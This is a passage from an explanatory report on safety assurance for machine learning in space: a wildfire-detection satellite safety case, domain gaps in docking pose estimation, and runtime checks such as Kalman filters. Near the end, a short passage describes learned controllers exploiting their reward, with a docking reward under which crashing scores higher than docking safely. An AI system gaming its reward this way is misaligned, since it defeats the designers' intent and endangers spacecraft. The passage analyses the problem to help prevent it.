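The limit on label positions creates another gap. A label may extend up to 6 pixels beyond the real fire, and the network's mask may extend almost 6 pixels beyond the fire. Tests measure the mask against the label, so a mask that extends nearly 12 pixels (360 metres) beyond the real fire could pass. The team could close this gap by dividing the 200-metre allowance among the labels, the network and the satellite's pointing.

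### The internal test

The first version of the network worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. The team traced the problem to a lack of examples of fires cut by the edge of a tile. They then divided the pictures into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, adapted the network and retrained it. AMLAS is designed for this kind of return to the data after a poor result.

To choose between candidate models, the team measured intersection over union, which is the area where the network's mask and the label overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1. On 1,000 labelled tiles, the average over fire and non-fire pixels was 0.93. The team counted a tile as a missed fire if its fire score was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if its non-fire score was below 0.99. By these rules, the network missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues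 conclude that it found 99.2 per cent of visible fires, above the required 95 per cent.

That percentage uses the wrong total. The eight missed tiles are 0.8 per cent of all 1,000 tiles, but the requirement concerns the share of fires that the network misses. Eight misses would be 1.6 per cent if 500 tiles contained fires, but 8 per cent if only 100 did, and the network would fail. It passes only if at least 160 tiles contained fires, and the paper does not give that number.

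The rule for false alarms is also lenient. On a tile without a fire, the network can mark 23 of the 2,304 pixels as burning and still score just above 0.99. At 30 metres per pixel, those 23 pixels cover about two hectares, whereas the smallest fire the network has to find covers a single pixel. The team chose both thresholds after analysing the scores, which makes the absence of false alarms less convincing.

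It is even unclear whether the eight tiles were missed fires or false alarms. A year earlier, Ireland and colleagues reported that the model correctly classified 100 per cent of positives and 99.2 per cent of negatives, which would make the errors false alarms. The scoring rule may explain the confusion. If the network marks a few pixels on a tile without a fire, the overlap is zero, so the rule counts a small false alarm as a missed fire. The difference matters because a full picture contains about 1,435 tiles, and false alarms on 0.8 per cent of them would mean about 11 false fires in each picture, every five seconds.

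### Verification by a separate team

People from another organisation collected new pictures for verification and did not tell the developers which ones contained fires. They looked for difficult cases in New Zealand's rainforest, North Dakota's farmland, Greater Tokyo, industrial New England and the Canadian prairies.

The network failed on every urban picture, with many false detections in each. This fits the weakness the team had already noticed in the labels. The network also failed on another picture because the mask was not close enough to the fire, and the team was still investigating why. It passed on all the others. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use.

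Documenting this limit is honest but does not enforce it. To enforce it, the satellite or the ground station would need a map of towns and a rule that suppresses alerts inside them. That rule would also suppress alerts about real fires, and a fire that has reached the edge of a town threatens more people than one deep in a forest. The team has therefore moved the problem from the model to the system, which needs a new requirement and someone responsible for meeting it.

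The verification pictures also have gaps. The separate team varied land type, fire size and cloud cover but not time of day or season. Its small fires were under 30 metres long, below the smallest size the network has to find, and its large ones were over 100 metres. The team did not test the sizes in between, which make up most of the range in the requirements. Even a full set of these combinations would contain only 45 pictures, too few to establish a detection rate of 95 per cent.

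The team used the Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), NASA's existing satellite fire service, to look up known fires. This was a practical way to find pictures of fires, but a test built on fires that FIRMS has already detected can't show whether the new network would find the ones FIRMS misses.

### A simulated pass over Oregon

For the deployment stage, the team installed the software on a development kit for a space computer and fed it Landsat 8 pictures of Oregon from a day in September 2020 when fires were especially widespread. Marking the fires in a picture took 3.57 seconds, and the whole process took 4.84 seconds. The next picture arrives after five seconds, so the computer had only 3 per cent of its time to spare. ECSS's reference value for spare processor capacity at acceptance is 25 per cent.

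The network made 921 separate detections during the pass. The team had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but the satellites had taken their images at different times, and the fires had changed in between. People inspected the detections by eye instead. Some pixels were ambiguous, so they counted the errors under three sets of rules, from generous to critical.

| Rules for doubtful pixels | Missed fires | False alarms |
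|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Even under the critical rules, the network missed less than 1 per cent of the fires that the inspectors could see. This good result comes from a day with many large fires, however, and the inspectors looked at the same infrared bands as the network, so both would have missed any fire too faint to show in those bands.

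The false-alarm results are much harder to defend. Hawkins and colleagues write that the network met the limit of 52 false alarms a month under the moderate rules, with 27, and "marginally missed" it under the critical ones, with 96. But both counts come from a single simulated pass. Two passes like this would produce 54 false alarms under the moderate rules, which is already over the monthly limit. Such busy days are unusual, so multiplying the count by every pass in a month would exaggerate the problem, but the test still gives no reason to think that the network meets the requirement. Donnell (2022), in *Requirements and design considerations for edge applications on EO missions*, reports 53 false alarms under a moderate threshold and more fairly describes compliance as partial.

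After launch, the team would compare detections with other sources on the ground and could then update the software. The satellite would also send small pictures with its alerts so people could check them. Checking these pictures works well for finding false alarms but poorly for finding missed fires, because a missed fire produces no alert and its picture goes to the back of the queue or may never reach the ground. The team could find some missed fires by reserving one or two of the 30 picture slots in each pass for random pictures without alerts.

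### Where the targets came from

Hawkins and colleagues allow a project to base its acceptable risk on an existing system, on standards or on the views of experts and users. ACTIONS mainly used an existing system, FIRMS. The new service must detect 95 per cent of fires, matching FIRMS, which misses 5 per cent. Ireland and colleagues put the location accuracy of FIRMS at about 200 metres, but the later safety case puts it at 375 metres or 1 kilometre, depending on the instrument. With the later figures, the new service's location target would be an improvement on FIRMS.

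Comparing a new system with one already in use is sensible and gives reviewers a number they can trace, but the comparison has to cover the same area and the same task. FIRMS reports about 5,000 wildfires a month across the United States, of which about 52 are false alarms. The ACTIONS team used that national total as its limit for Oregon, which covers about 2.6 per cent of the country. Oregon's share by area would be between one and two false alarms a month. Because Oregon has more wildfires than most states, a fair limit would probably be higher than that, but still well below 52.

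Comparing the share of detections that are false avoids the problem of area. For FIRMS, the share is about 1 per cent. In the simulated pass, it was 2.9 per cent under the moderate rules and 10.4 per cent under the critical ones, so the new service did worse than FIRMS on this measure unless the generous rules are right.

None of the targets is derived from the harm itself. A different analysis might derive them from how many false alarms a fire crew can handle before it reaches a real fire late, or from how much damage a fire does while it goes unnoticed. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also accept comparison with existing systems as a practical choice, but they stress that nobody has a definitive way to derive such targets for learned components.

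### What the argument leaves to everyone else

The three-hour requirement shows how a component can have a good safety case even though the service that uses it fails. Donnell reports that the service meets the requirement with 188 satellites and one ground station, but the safety case describes eight satellites. The team did not assign this requirement to the AI component, so the difference does not affect any claim about it, but it could determine whether a warning arrives in time.

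More satellites would not solve the whole problem, because the University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements* lists the assumption that the satellites never operate in darkness. The earliest time of day it defines begins at 7 am and the latest ends at 6 pm. A fire that starts just after 6 pm could therefore burn for 13 hours before any satellite looks for it. The guidance limits the requirement to "visible" fires, but the journal version of the safety case omits that word.

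The same list includes the assumption that each picture matches its expected position on the ground. From 450 kilometres up, a pointing error of a tenth of a degree shifts the picture by about 785 metres on the ground. The alert would then send the fire service to the wrong place, even if every pixel of the mask were right. The argument needs evidence from the satellite's pointing system to support a claim of 200-metre accuracy.

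The safety case leaves an assumption about the camera unstated, and the published figures are inconsistent. The satellite moves over the ground at 7.14 kilometres per second, so it travels 35.7 kilometres between pictures. According to the safety case, each picture covers 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. Even with the longer side along the direction of travel, the camera would miss a strip of about 3 kilometres between pictures, or 9 per cent of the ground under the satellite's path. The requirement to find 95 per cent of fires applies only to fires the camera captures, so fires in these gaps would not lower the score.

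Those dimensions also imply pixels of about 12 to 15 metres, while the network was trained on pictures with 30-metre pixels. A fire would therefore span at least twice as many pixels across as a similar fire in the training data. If the flight camera has 30-metre pixels, the pictures overlap and this mismatch disappears, but then the stated coverage is wrong. All the training, verification and simulation pictures came from Landsat 8, so none of the tests could show which pixel size is correct for the flight camera.

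The design relies on a single ground station at the far end of Oregon and on people who check alerts before acting. The team defends its limit on false alarms partly by arguing that responders may have other information, such as reports from local observers. But CEOS's *Space-based Data For Wildfires*, from an international committee of space agencies, describes a survey in which 87 per cent of 247 respondents said their organisations used satellite fire products, and fire managers reported a high degree of trust in them. Managers who trust the alerts may send crews without checking. If they do check each one, they lose some of the time the satellites were meant to save. They may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no fire, and the safety case has no requirement to warn them that the satellites cannot detect fires at night.

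### Criticism of safety cases and the replies

The best-known criticism of safety cases is in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

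The wildfire case partly supports this criticism. The wrong total in the internal test and the comparison of one pass with a monthly limit both made the results look better. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, but a reviewer assigned to prove the service unsafe would probably have noticed both.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise. Hawkins and colleagues say this, and their own paper supports it, because readers can find its mistakes from the numbers it contains. They could not have done so from a certificate or a single accuracy figure. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and concentrating on the main risks. In the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, a separate verification team did much of what Leveson asks for and found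 the most serious weakness in the network. ACTIONS also reports that the documents helped the team communicate with customers and build trust, a benefit worth having only if someone has first tried hard to find flaws in the argument.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out a narrower weakness in AMLAS, which is that its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. They therefore don't cover night-time fires or the behaviour of fire managers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, reply that AMLAS requires users to trace each model requirement back to a hazard of the whole system. They accept that this is not enough by itself and tell users to combine it with guidance for the wider system. They also leave basic questions open, including how to define precise measures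 for the model's safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

Dong and colleagues put more emphasis on probability, weighting a network's error rate on each kind of input by how often the system will meet that input. Suppose 1 per cent of Oregon's tiles are urban, and the network raises a false alarm on one in ten urban tiles but only one in 100,000 others. Urban tiles would then account for about 99 per cent of all false alarms. With a calculation like this, the ACTIONS team could have seen how much its urban problem mattered. Paterson and colleagues object that such work gives developers too little guidance on connecting the safety argument to the steps of building a model. The two approaches work well together, since AMLAS organises the evidence and the probabilities show which parts of it matter most.

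### What changed in AMLAS in 2025

The 2025 article keeps the six stages but rewrites the last one. In the 2021 version, the team predicted the network's likely mistakes, recorded them in an "erroneous behaviour log" and showed that the rest of the system could detect and tolerate them. In the new version, the team lists its assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, then checks the real equipment against the list and tests the installed component under a written plan. For ACTIONS, the list would include pixel size and picture area, so the check would probably have exposed the conflicting camera figures.

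Paterson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component's performance during use and switches to a backup if performance falls too low. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the original requirements out of date. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly detected the disease but marked too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and the team revised the hazard analysis after discovering it. A fire service might find a similar hazard if crews began using the mask to judge the size of a fire, because nobody had set a requirement for that task.

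Under the rewritten argument pattern, the team must show that it can manage any broken assumptions, but it no longer makes a separate claim about tolerating the network's predicted mistakes. This leaves a gap, because a network can miss an ordinary forest fire in good light, with the right camera and software, even when every assumption on the list holds. The article's text does call for recovery mechanisms when performance falls short, but a team that only fills in the diagram could overlook them. The team could avoid this by keeping the old log next to the new list of assumptions.

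## Camera-based docking: hazards from the training data

A team that wants to dock with a broken satellite often has no pictures of it in orbit, so it trains a neural network on computer-generated images instead. During the approach, the network has to estimate distances from real photographs that may look unlike anything in its training set.

A spacecraft (the chaser) may dock with another (the target) to refuel, repair or remove it. A broken satellite sends no data about its position and may carry no markers to steer by, so the chaser has to work out the target's pose (its position and orientation) with its own sensors. A single camera is attractive because it is light and uses little power. By comparison, Church and Nikolian (2026) report in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* that a laser sensor of the type used to dock the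 servicing spacecraft MEV-1 weighs 12 to 15 kilograms and draws about 71 watts.

### From a picture to a range

At a distance of kilometres, the target is only a dot, and the chaser tracks its direction. Once the camera can resolve the target's shape, a longer chain of software takes over. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, describe the usual steps:

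1. A detector finds the target and cuts out the part of the picture around it. This preserves detail when the software shrinks the picture to the small size that the network accepts.
2. The network looks for known points on the target, such as corners and antenna tips. For each point it produces a heatmap, whose peak marks the likely location and whose spread indicates the uncertainty.
3. A geometric solver finds the pose that best fits these locations, using the points' coordinates in a 3D model of the target.
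4. A navigation filter combines the result with earlier estimates and a prediction of how the spacecraft move.

A controller then uses the filter's estimate to fire the thrusters, as the next section describes.

The solver calculates range from how large the target looks. Two points a distance L apart, seen face-on from a range d, appear w = fL/d pixels apart, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 3,000 and two antenna tips are 0.5 metres apart. From 1.8 metres away, they appear 833 pixels apart. If glare hides the tips and the network places them only 750 pixels apart, the solver calculates a range of 2 metres.

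An error in the estimated range could cause a collision. Suppose the chaser closes in at 5 centimetres per second and should stop 2 metres from the target's centre, where a robot arm can grasp it. Parts of both spacecraft stick out, so they touch at 1.8 metres. If the range estimate is 20 centimetres too long, the chaser hits the target before it starts to brake. An error in the estimated orientation can send the arm towards a solar panel instead of the part it should grasp.

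### Why the training pictures are synthetic

Training takes tens of thousands of pictures, each labelled with the exact pose, and close approaches in orbit are too rare to supply them. Developers usually render the pictures from a computer model of the target, train the network on the ground and upload its weights to the chaser, according to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025). The labels are exact because the software renders each picture from a specified pose.

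The weakness of this method is the domain gap, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For a docking camera, the gap has several causes:

- Deep shadow: with no air to scatter sunlight, the contrast between lit and shaded parts is extreme, as *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) explains.
- Glare and reflections: metal and foil can overexpose the camera and hide the target's outline.
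- Camera noise: real pictures are noisier than rendered ones, and the camera deteriorates in orbit.
- An outdated or simplified model: the real target may have faded surfaces, a bent antenna or parts that the model leaves out.

The first three mainly affect what the network detects. An outdated spacecraft model can also cause errors in the solver. Suppose a collision has bent the antennas so that their tips are 0.45 metres apart instead of 0.5. From 1.8 metres away, the tips appear 750 pixels apart. Even if the network locates them perfectly, the solver uses the old spacing and calculates a distance of 2 metres. More training pictures from the old model would not correct this error.

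Networks are sensitive to changes in appearance partly because many rely more on surface texture than on shape. Park and D'Amico therefore altered the training images at random, for example by giving them the textures of paintings. With three such methods, one network's average rotation error fell from 13.2 to 8.5 degrees on laboratory images taken under a strong lamp. But its error on synthetic validation images rose from 0.64 to 0.72 degrees, so a team that tested only on synthetic images would have rejected the change that helped most with real ones.

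### SPEED+ and the 2021 competition

The first international competition on this problem (*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge*, 2019) did little to expose the gap because it ranked teams on synthetic pictures. For the second, Stanford University and ESA built *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021), a dataset with a harder test. It combines 59,960 synthetic pictures of Tango, a small satellite from the PRISMA mission, with 9,531 photographs of a half-size model.

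The photographs came from a dark room at Stanford in which one robot arm held the model and another moved the camera. Tracking cameras and the arms' own sensors supplied the true pose, to within millimetres at close range. Light boxes imitated the soft light reflected by the Earth in 6,740 of the pictures, and a lamp as strong as sunlight produced glare and hard shadows in the other 2,791.

The researchers trained an existing network on the synthetic pictures alone. On new synthetic pictures, its average error was 3.7 degrees in rotation and 0.14 metres in position. On laboratory photographs, the errors rose to 44.5 degrees and 2.25 metres in soft light, and to 81 degrees and 14.6 metres under the lamp, although the camera was never more than about 10 metres from the model spacecraft. When the researchers trained the same network on laboratory photographs, its rotation error on other laboratory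 photographs fell to about 6 degrees. The photographs therefore contained enough information, and the network had failed because its training data looked different.

ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) competition ran from October 2021 to March 2022. Teams received the laboratory pictures without their labels, and both winners used them in training. ESA acknowledged that developers would not normally have such pictures before a mission. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) reports that some leading teams also tuned their methods to the test conditions or reconstructed the target's 3D model to render more training data. These were sensible ways to win, but the winning scores are weak evidence of how a system would perform when it first encounters a real target.

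| Network | Year | Rotation error, soft light | Rotation error, strong lamp | Trained with laboratory pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED+ baseline | 2021 | 44.53° | 80.95° | No |
| TangoUnchained (soft-light winner) | 2022 | 3.19° | 4.30° | Yes |
| lava1302 (strong-lamp winner) | 2022 | 6.66° | 2.73° | Yes |
| EagerNet | 2023 | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| SPNv3, largest version | 2024 | 2.03° | 3.40° | No |
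| Church and Nikolian | 2026 | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

The photographs also omit some of the worst conditions. Of the 3,000 pictures taken under the lamp, the researchers removed 209, either because the glare was so strong that a person could not estimate the pose or because they could not edit out the robot arm properly. That was fair for a competition, but the tests for a safety case should include the unreadable pictures, because the chaser may take similar ones and must recognise that it cannot use them.

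### The best results in 2026

In September 2026, Church and Nikolian published the lowest errors in the table. They started from DINOv3, a large network that Meta had trained on general images, and adapted it with synthetic pictures of Tango. Their best version combines three networks of 840 million parameters each and shows each network every picture in four rotations. Half of its position errors are below 2.5 centimetres in soft light and 3.4 centimetres under the lamp. FastPose-ViT, another recent method, is less accurate. It calculates the pose directly without first locating points on the target, and its average error on the same photographs is above 11 degrees.

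Average error figures hide the rare large errors, which matter most for safety. The best version was wrong by more than 30 degrees on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, or 0.14 per cent. Many of these pictures were nearly black or washed out by glare. Tango is almost symmetrical, so the network often confused the two sides and produced a mirror image of the true pose. Most of these flipped poses still had a plausible distance. In tests of single networks, a check on the distance caught only one flip in each of the two lighting conditions.

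The test also skipped detection, the first step of the chain, because Church and Nikolian cut out the target using its known position. A real detector makes mistakes. In *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery* (2021), the cut-out contained the whole of a Cygnus cargo spacecraft in 98 per cent of the synthetic test pictures. Church and Nikolian enlarged and shifted the cut-outs during training to prepare the network for such mistakes, but the error rate of the complete chain could still be higher than 0.14 per cent.

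Another reason for caution is that researchers have been comparing methods on the same photographs since 2021, and Church and Nikolian also used them to choose some settings. As a check, they chose settings on the even-numbered pictures and tested on the odd-numbered ones, with similar results, so they probably did not tune the network to individual pictures. But both halves show the same model spacecraft in the same room, so the check does not test whether the method suits a different spacecraft or camera.

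### Pictures from orbit

There is much less evidence from orbit. A separate dataset, prisma25, contains 25 labelled photographs of the real Tango, taken in orbit during the PRISMA mission. Park and D'Amico's network SPNv3, trained only on synthetic pictures, had an average rotation error of about 1.8 degrees on them, compared with 3.2 degrees in soft laboratory light and 4.5 degrees under the lamp. This is encouraging because the laboratory model is made of cheaper materials that reflect light differently from the real satellite.

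Laboratory scores did not reliably predict which networks would do well on the flight pictures. Two of the many networks that Park and D'Amico compared had average errors of 10.2 and 10.6 degrees on the lamp-lit laboratory pictures, but 1.9 and 37.9 degrees respectively on the flight pictures. The comparison is crude because there were only 25 flight pictures, so a single pose that is wrong by 180 degrees adds 7.2 degrees to the average. Even so, a few such errors in 25 pictures would be a serious problem for a docking system.

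In 2021, Park and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used such a network in space, mainly for lack of suitable training pictures. The studies from 2024 and 2026 still relied on laboratory photographs, sometimes along with the 25 from PRISMA. *GAP-GDRNet* (2026) used no photographs of real spacecraft and made no claim about performance on them.

ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (September 2026) reports laboratory trials of two camera systems that should guide a spacecraft from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres. *Infinite Orbits and Open Cosmos Plan 'Tom & Jerry' Space Rendezvous Mission* (Jewett, 2026) describes a planned pair of satellites that will practise manoeuvres and inspection in low Earth orbit. Labelled pictures from rendezvous missions like these would be valuable even if a conventional system did the steering.

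### How many tests are enough

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of approaches fail, a project needs about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure, by the 3/n rule from the first section. The exact number is 2,995, which is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 rounded up.

Nobody will fly 2,995 test approaches, and counting pictures instead would overstate the evidence. An approach from 10 metres at 5 centimetres per second takes about 200 seconds, so at five pictures a second, three approaches produce 3,000 pictures. The Sun, the target and the camera hardly change between one picture and the next, so if the network handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next.

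A common approximation for the number of independent trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of pictures, m is the number of pictures per approach and ρ is the correlation between failures within an approach. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about six independent trials. Six trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 39 per cent. The team cannot measure ρ from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count each approach as one trial. Three approaches without a failure show only that the rate is below 63 per cent. A faster camera would add pictures without lowering either limit.

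The SPEED+ photographs show random poses, so they are more varied than pictures from one approach. If all 9,531 were independent, the 13 large errors would support an error rate below about 0.22 per cent per picture. At one picture every two seconds, an approach has 100 pictures. If errors occurred at random at the observed rate of 0.14 per cent, about one approach in eight would contain at least one. The filter can usually ignore a single bad picture. If the errors cluster in darkness or glare, they affect fewer approaches, but each affected approach may have many bad pictures in a row.

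A test result applies only to conditions like those tested, however many trials there are. If the Sun shines into the camera in 5 per cent of approaches, a random set of 2,995 contains about 150 such cases. If none of those 150 failed, that would show only that the failure rate in that light is below about 2 per cent. The project could run more tests in that light or forbid docking when the Sun is in that position. Tests on one laboratory model also do not show how the system would perform if an antenna were bent.

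### The Kalman filter check

The ECSS machine learning handbook gives a docking example in which a network estimates the distance to the target and a collision would be catastrophic. As a safety cage, the designers add a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next measurement and corrects its prediction with the actual one. The filter calculates a permitted range for the distance, and an estimate outside it can raise an alarm. The spacecraft then relies on its other sensors or moves away.

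For a chaser that closes in at 5 centimetres per second and takes a picture every two seconds, the distance should fall by 10 centimetres between pictures. If the last estimate was 10 metres, the filter predicts 9.9. Suppose it allows a difference of 30 centimetres. A reading of 12 metres would raise the alarm, while a reading of 9.95 would pass. The filter then corrects its prediction by a fraction K of the difference:

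new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If K is 0.2, a reading of 9.95 metres moves the estimate from 9.90 to 9.91.

This check works well against sudden errors. Park and D'Amico, citing earlier work, report that a well-designed filter can track a target even when the domain gap makes the network less accurate. But the filter bases its prediction on its previous estimate, which depends partly on the network's earlier readings. The check therefore mostly compares the network's new readings with its earlier ones, and it can miss an error that grows slowly.

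Suppose glare spreads across the target during the approach and makes each distance reading too long, with the error growing by 2.5 millimetres per picture. Because the filter keeps correcting its estimate towards the readings, the difference between reading and prediction levels off at 2.5 / 0.2 = 12.5 millimetres, far below the 300 millimetres that would raise an alarm. After 82 pictures, the true distance is 1.80 metres but the filter's estimate is just under 2 metres, so the chaser begins to brake only as it hits the target.

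The team could add up the filter's corrections, which total almost 20 centimetres by then, but an error in the assumed speed would have the same effect. The readings also fit a chaser closing in at 4.875 centimetres per second instead of 5, so the check needs an independent speed measurement accurate to about a millimetre per second. Many filters estimate speed as well as distance, and such a filter would fit the readings by estimating a lower speed than planned.

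A small laser rangefinder accurate to 5 centimetres would reveal the error even if the speed were unknown. It would also catch the error from the bent antennas, which is present from the first picture and so causes no jump for the filter to detect. A rangefinder adds back some of the mass saved by using only a camera, but it needs to measure only one distance. Elsewhere, the ECSS handbook recommends planning for inputs that drift and periodically readjusting their offset. For docking, a rangefinder could provide the reference for that adjustment.

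The check in the example also covers only distance, so it would miss most of the flipped poses, which had plausible distances. A filter that tracks orientation could reject a sudden flip, because a satellite cannot turn around in two seconds. It would help less if the first pose was flipped.

Another part of the handbook suggests switching on the safety cage only when a distance measurement shows that the target is near. If the network supplies that measurement and overestimates the distance, the protection against this error is delayed. The measurement should come from a separate source, or the cage should run throughout the approach.

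Training in orbit could make a slow error permanent. Park and D'Amico propose adjusting the network during the mission, using the filter's estimates as labels for new pictures. This closed the gap in orientation in earlier tests, but it depends on the filter first settling on the right answer. If the filter's estimates are off by 20 centimetres, the new labels will be too, and the network will learn to reproduce the error. The team should therefore compare the labels with an independent range measurement before using them.

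### Uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar pictures

The filter could ignore a bad picture if it received an accurate warning. The simplest warning comes from the network's own confidence, measured by the height of the peaks in its heatmaps. In Church and Nikolian's study, a single network with 840 million parameters had a typical confidence of about 0.9 on correct pictures and between 0.3 and 0.4 on flipped ones. Discarding the 2 per cent of pictures with the lowest confidence removed every flip. For a smaller network with 300 million parameters, this meant discarding 10 per cent. The researchers calculated these percentages afterwards from the test results, so a mission would have to fix its threshold in advance and test it on new pictures.

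In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) warn that such scores do not match the actual chance of an error and can be most misleading on real pictures. The two findings are compatible, because poorly calibrated scores can still help pick out the worst pictures.

Chenni and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. They ran a trained network on labelled calibration pictures and gave each picture a score:

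s = max over k of (pₖ × dₖ)

Here dₖ is the distance in pixels between the network's estimate of point k's location and the true location, and pₖ is the network's confidence in that estimate. The score is highest when the network is confident and wrong. With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold τ is the 900th smallest score. On a new picture, the software draws a circle of radius τ/pₖ around each estimated point and keeps every pose that puts all the points inside their circles. If no pose fits, the empty set serves as a warning.

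In theory, the set contains the true pose at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the network's faults. The proof assumes that the calibration pictures and the new pictures come from the same source. When the method was calibrated on synthetic pictures, the set contained the true pose for only 80.4 per cent of the SPEED+ photographs in soft light and 66.0 per cent of those under the lamp. With a target of 70 per cent, the figures were 10.4 and 1.5 per cent.

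Many of these failures were silent, meaning that the set contained poses but not the true one. In the worst case, silent failures occurred in 43.5 per cent of pictures. Oddly, with a target of 95 per cent, the set contained the true pose in almost 97 per cent of pictures in both kinds of light, so a team that tested only that setting would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers then used another network to make the synthetic calibration pictures look like the laboratory photographs. The target spacecraft's position in each picture stayed the same, so the labels remained valid. Silent failures fell to between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent for targets from 70 to 90 per cent, but precision also fell. In two example pictures with a 90 per cent target, the typical circle's radius grew from about 11 pixels to around 100. A silent failure is not always dangerous, since the true pose may lie just outside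 the set, but a docking team would have to find out how far outside it lies.

This repair also needs unlabelled photographs of the real target, and the researchers took theirs from the test images. A mission could collect some from a safe distance, send them to the ground and recalibrate before the final approach. But the light may change during the approach, and the method offers no guarantee for conditions missing from those photographs. The researchers add that pictures from one approach are correlated, which also breaks the assumption behind the proof.

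The distribution check from the European handbook, also called an out-of-distribution detector, works on the input instead. ECSS suggests switching to a conventional algorithm when the check raises an alarm. The threshold is hard to set for a network trained on synthetic pictures, because every real photograph differs somewhat from the training data. A strict detector would reject pictures that the network handles well, and a loose one could accept dangerous glare. The team therefore has to test whether the alarms coincide with large pose errors. The detector may also miss the error caused by the bent antennas, because the picture can look normal while the range is wrong.

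Each of these warnings leaves the chaser without an estimate for a while. Even if only 2 per cent of pictures are discarded, they may come one after another. If glare spoils the last quarter of an approach, the chaser loses 25 pictures in a row and travels 2.5 metres in 50 seconds without a new estimate. The designers therefore need to limit how long the chaser may continue without one. For example, it could back away after five missing pictures in a row, when it has moved half a metre.

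## Learned controllers for attitude and docking: hazards in the model

A learned controller commands the spacecraft directly, whereas the network behind a docking camera only estimates where the target is, so other software can check the estimate before the spacecraft moves. The controller reads the spacecraft's position, orientation and speed, sets the force of a thruster or the torque of a wheel, and repeats this every second or faster. Each command changes the next readings, so small errors can build up.

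Most spacecraft steer by short formulas. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, for example, applies a torque proportional to the pointing error, minus a term proportional to the rotation rate. Engineers can calculate in advance how the spacecraft will respond. But they have to tune such a controller for each spacecraft, and it may work badly if the spacecraft's mass changes or a part wears out. Researchers hope learned controllers will adapt better.

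### Reward and simulator

In reinforcement learning, a network tries commands in a simulator. A reward function scores the result of each step, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the total score. Engineers don't specify the correct command for each step, so the network's behaviour depends on how they wrote the reward function and the simulator.

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025, *LeLaR*) trained a controller in this way for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Once a second, the network reads 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the speeds of three reaction wheels. Reaction wheels are flywheels inside the satellite. When a motor speeds one up, the satellite turns the other way. The network, which has three hidden layers of 64 units, sets the torque of each wheel.

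The reward function strongly favours accuracy. The network earns up to 21 points for each second the spacecraft points within about 1 degree of the target direction, but at most 1 point a second while the spacecraft is turning towards it. The network loses points for turning the spacecraft away from the target, for rotating it faster than 10 degrees a second and for changing torque abruptly. It loses 200 points if it switches a wheel from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other.

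The simulator determines which conditions the network learns to handle. The team varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15 per cent either way, made the sensors noisier than ground tests had shown, and introduced errors of up to 25 per cent in the correction for the satellite's stray magnetism. This technique, called domain randomisation, rewards commands that work across the whole range. It provides no evidence of how the network will behave in conditions the team left out.

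### Shortcuts, instability and sudden commands

A reward function can give dangerous behaviour the highest score. Suppose a docking network loses 0.1 points for each second above the speed limit, loses 1 point for a crash, which ends the run, and gains 1 point for docking. If it arrives so fast that it needs 25 seconds to slow to the limit, a safe docking scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while an immediate crash scores −1, so training will favour the crash. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes a docking task with penalties of roughly these sizes. A reviewer can check for this problem before training by calculating the scores of a few unwanted runs.

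For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues penalized abrupt torque changes to prevent a similar shortcut, in which the network would exploit the penalty on rotation by switching between extreme commands. The trained network still gave more aggressive commands than the satellite's PD controller. This did no harm in these tests but could matter on a satellite with long, flexible solar panels.

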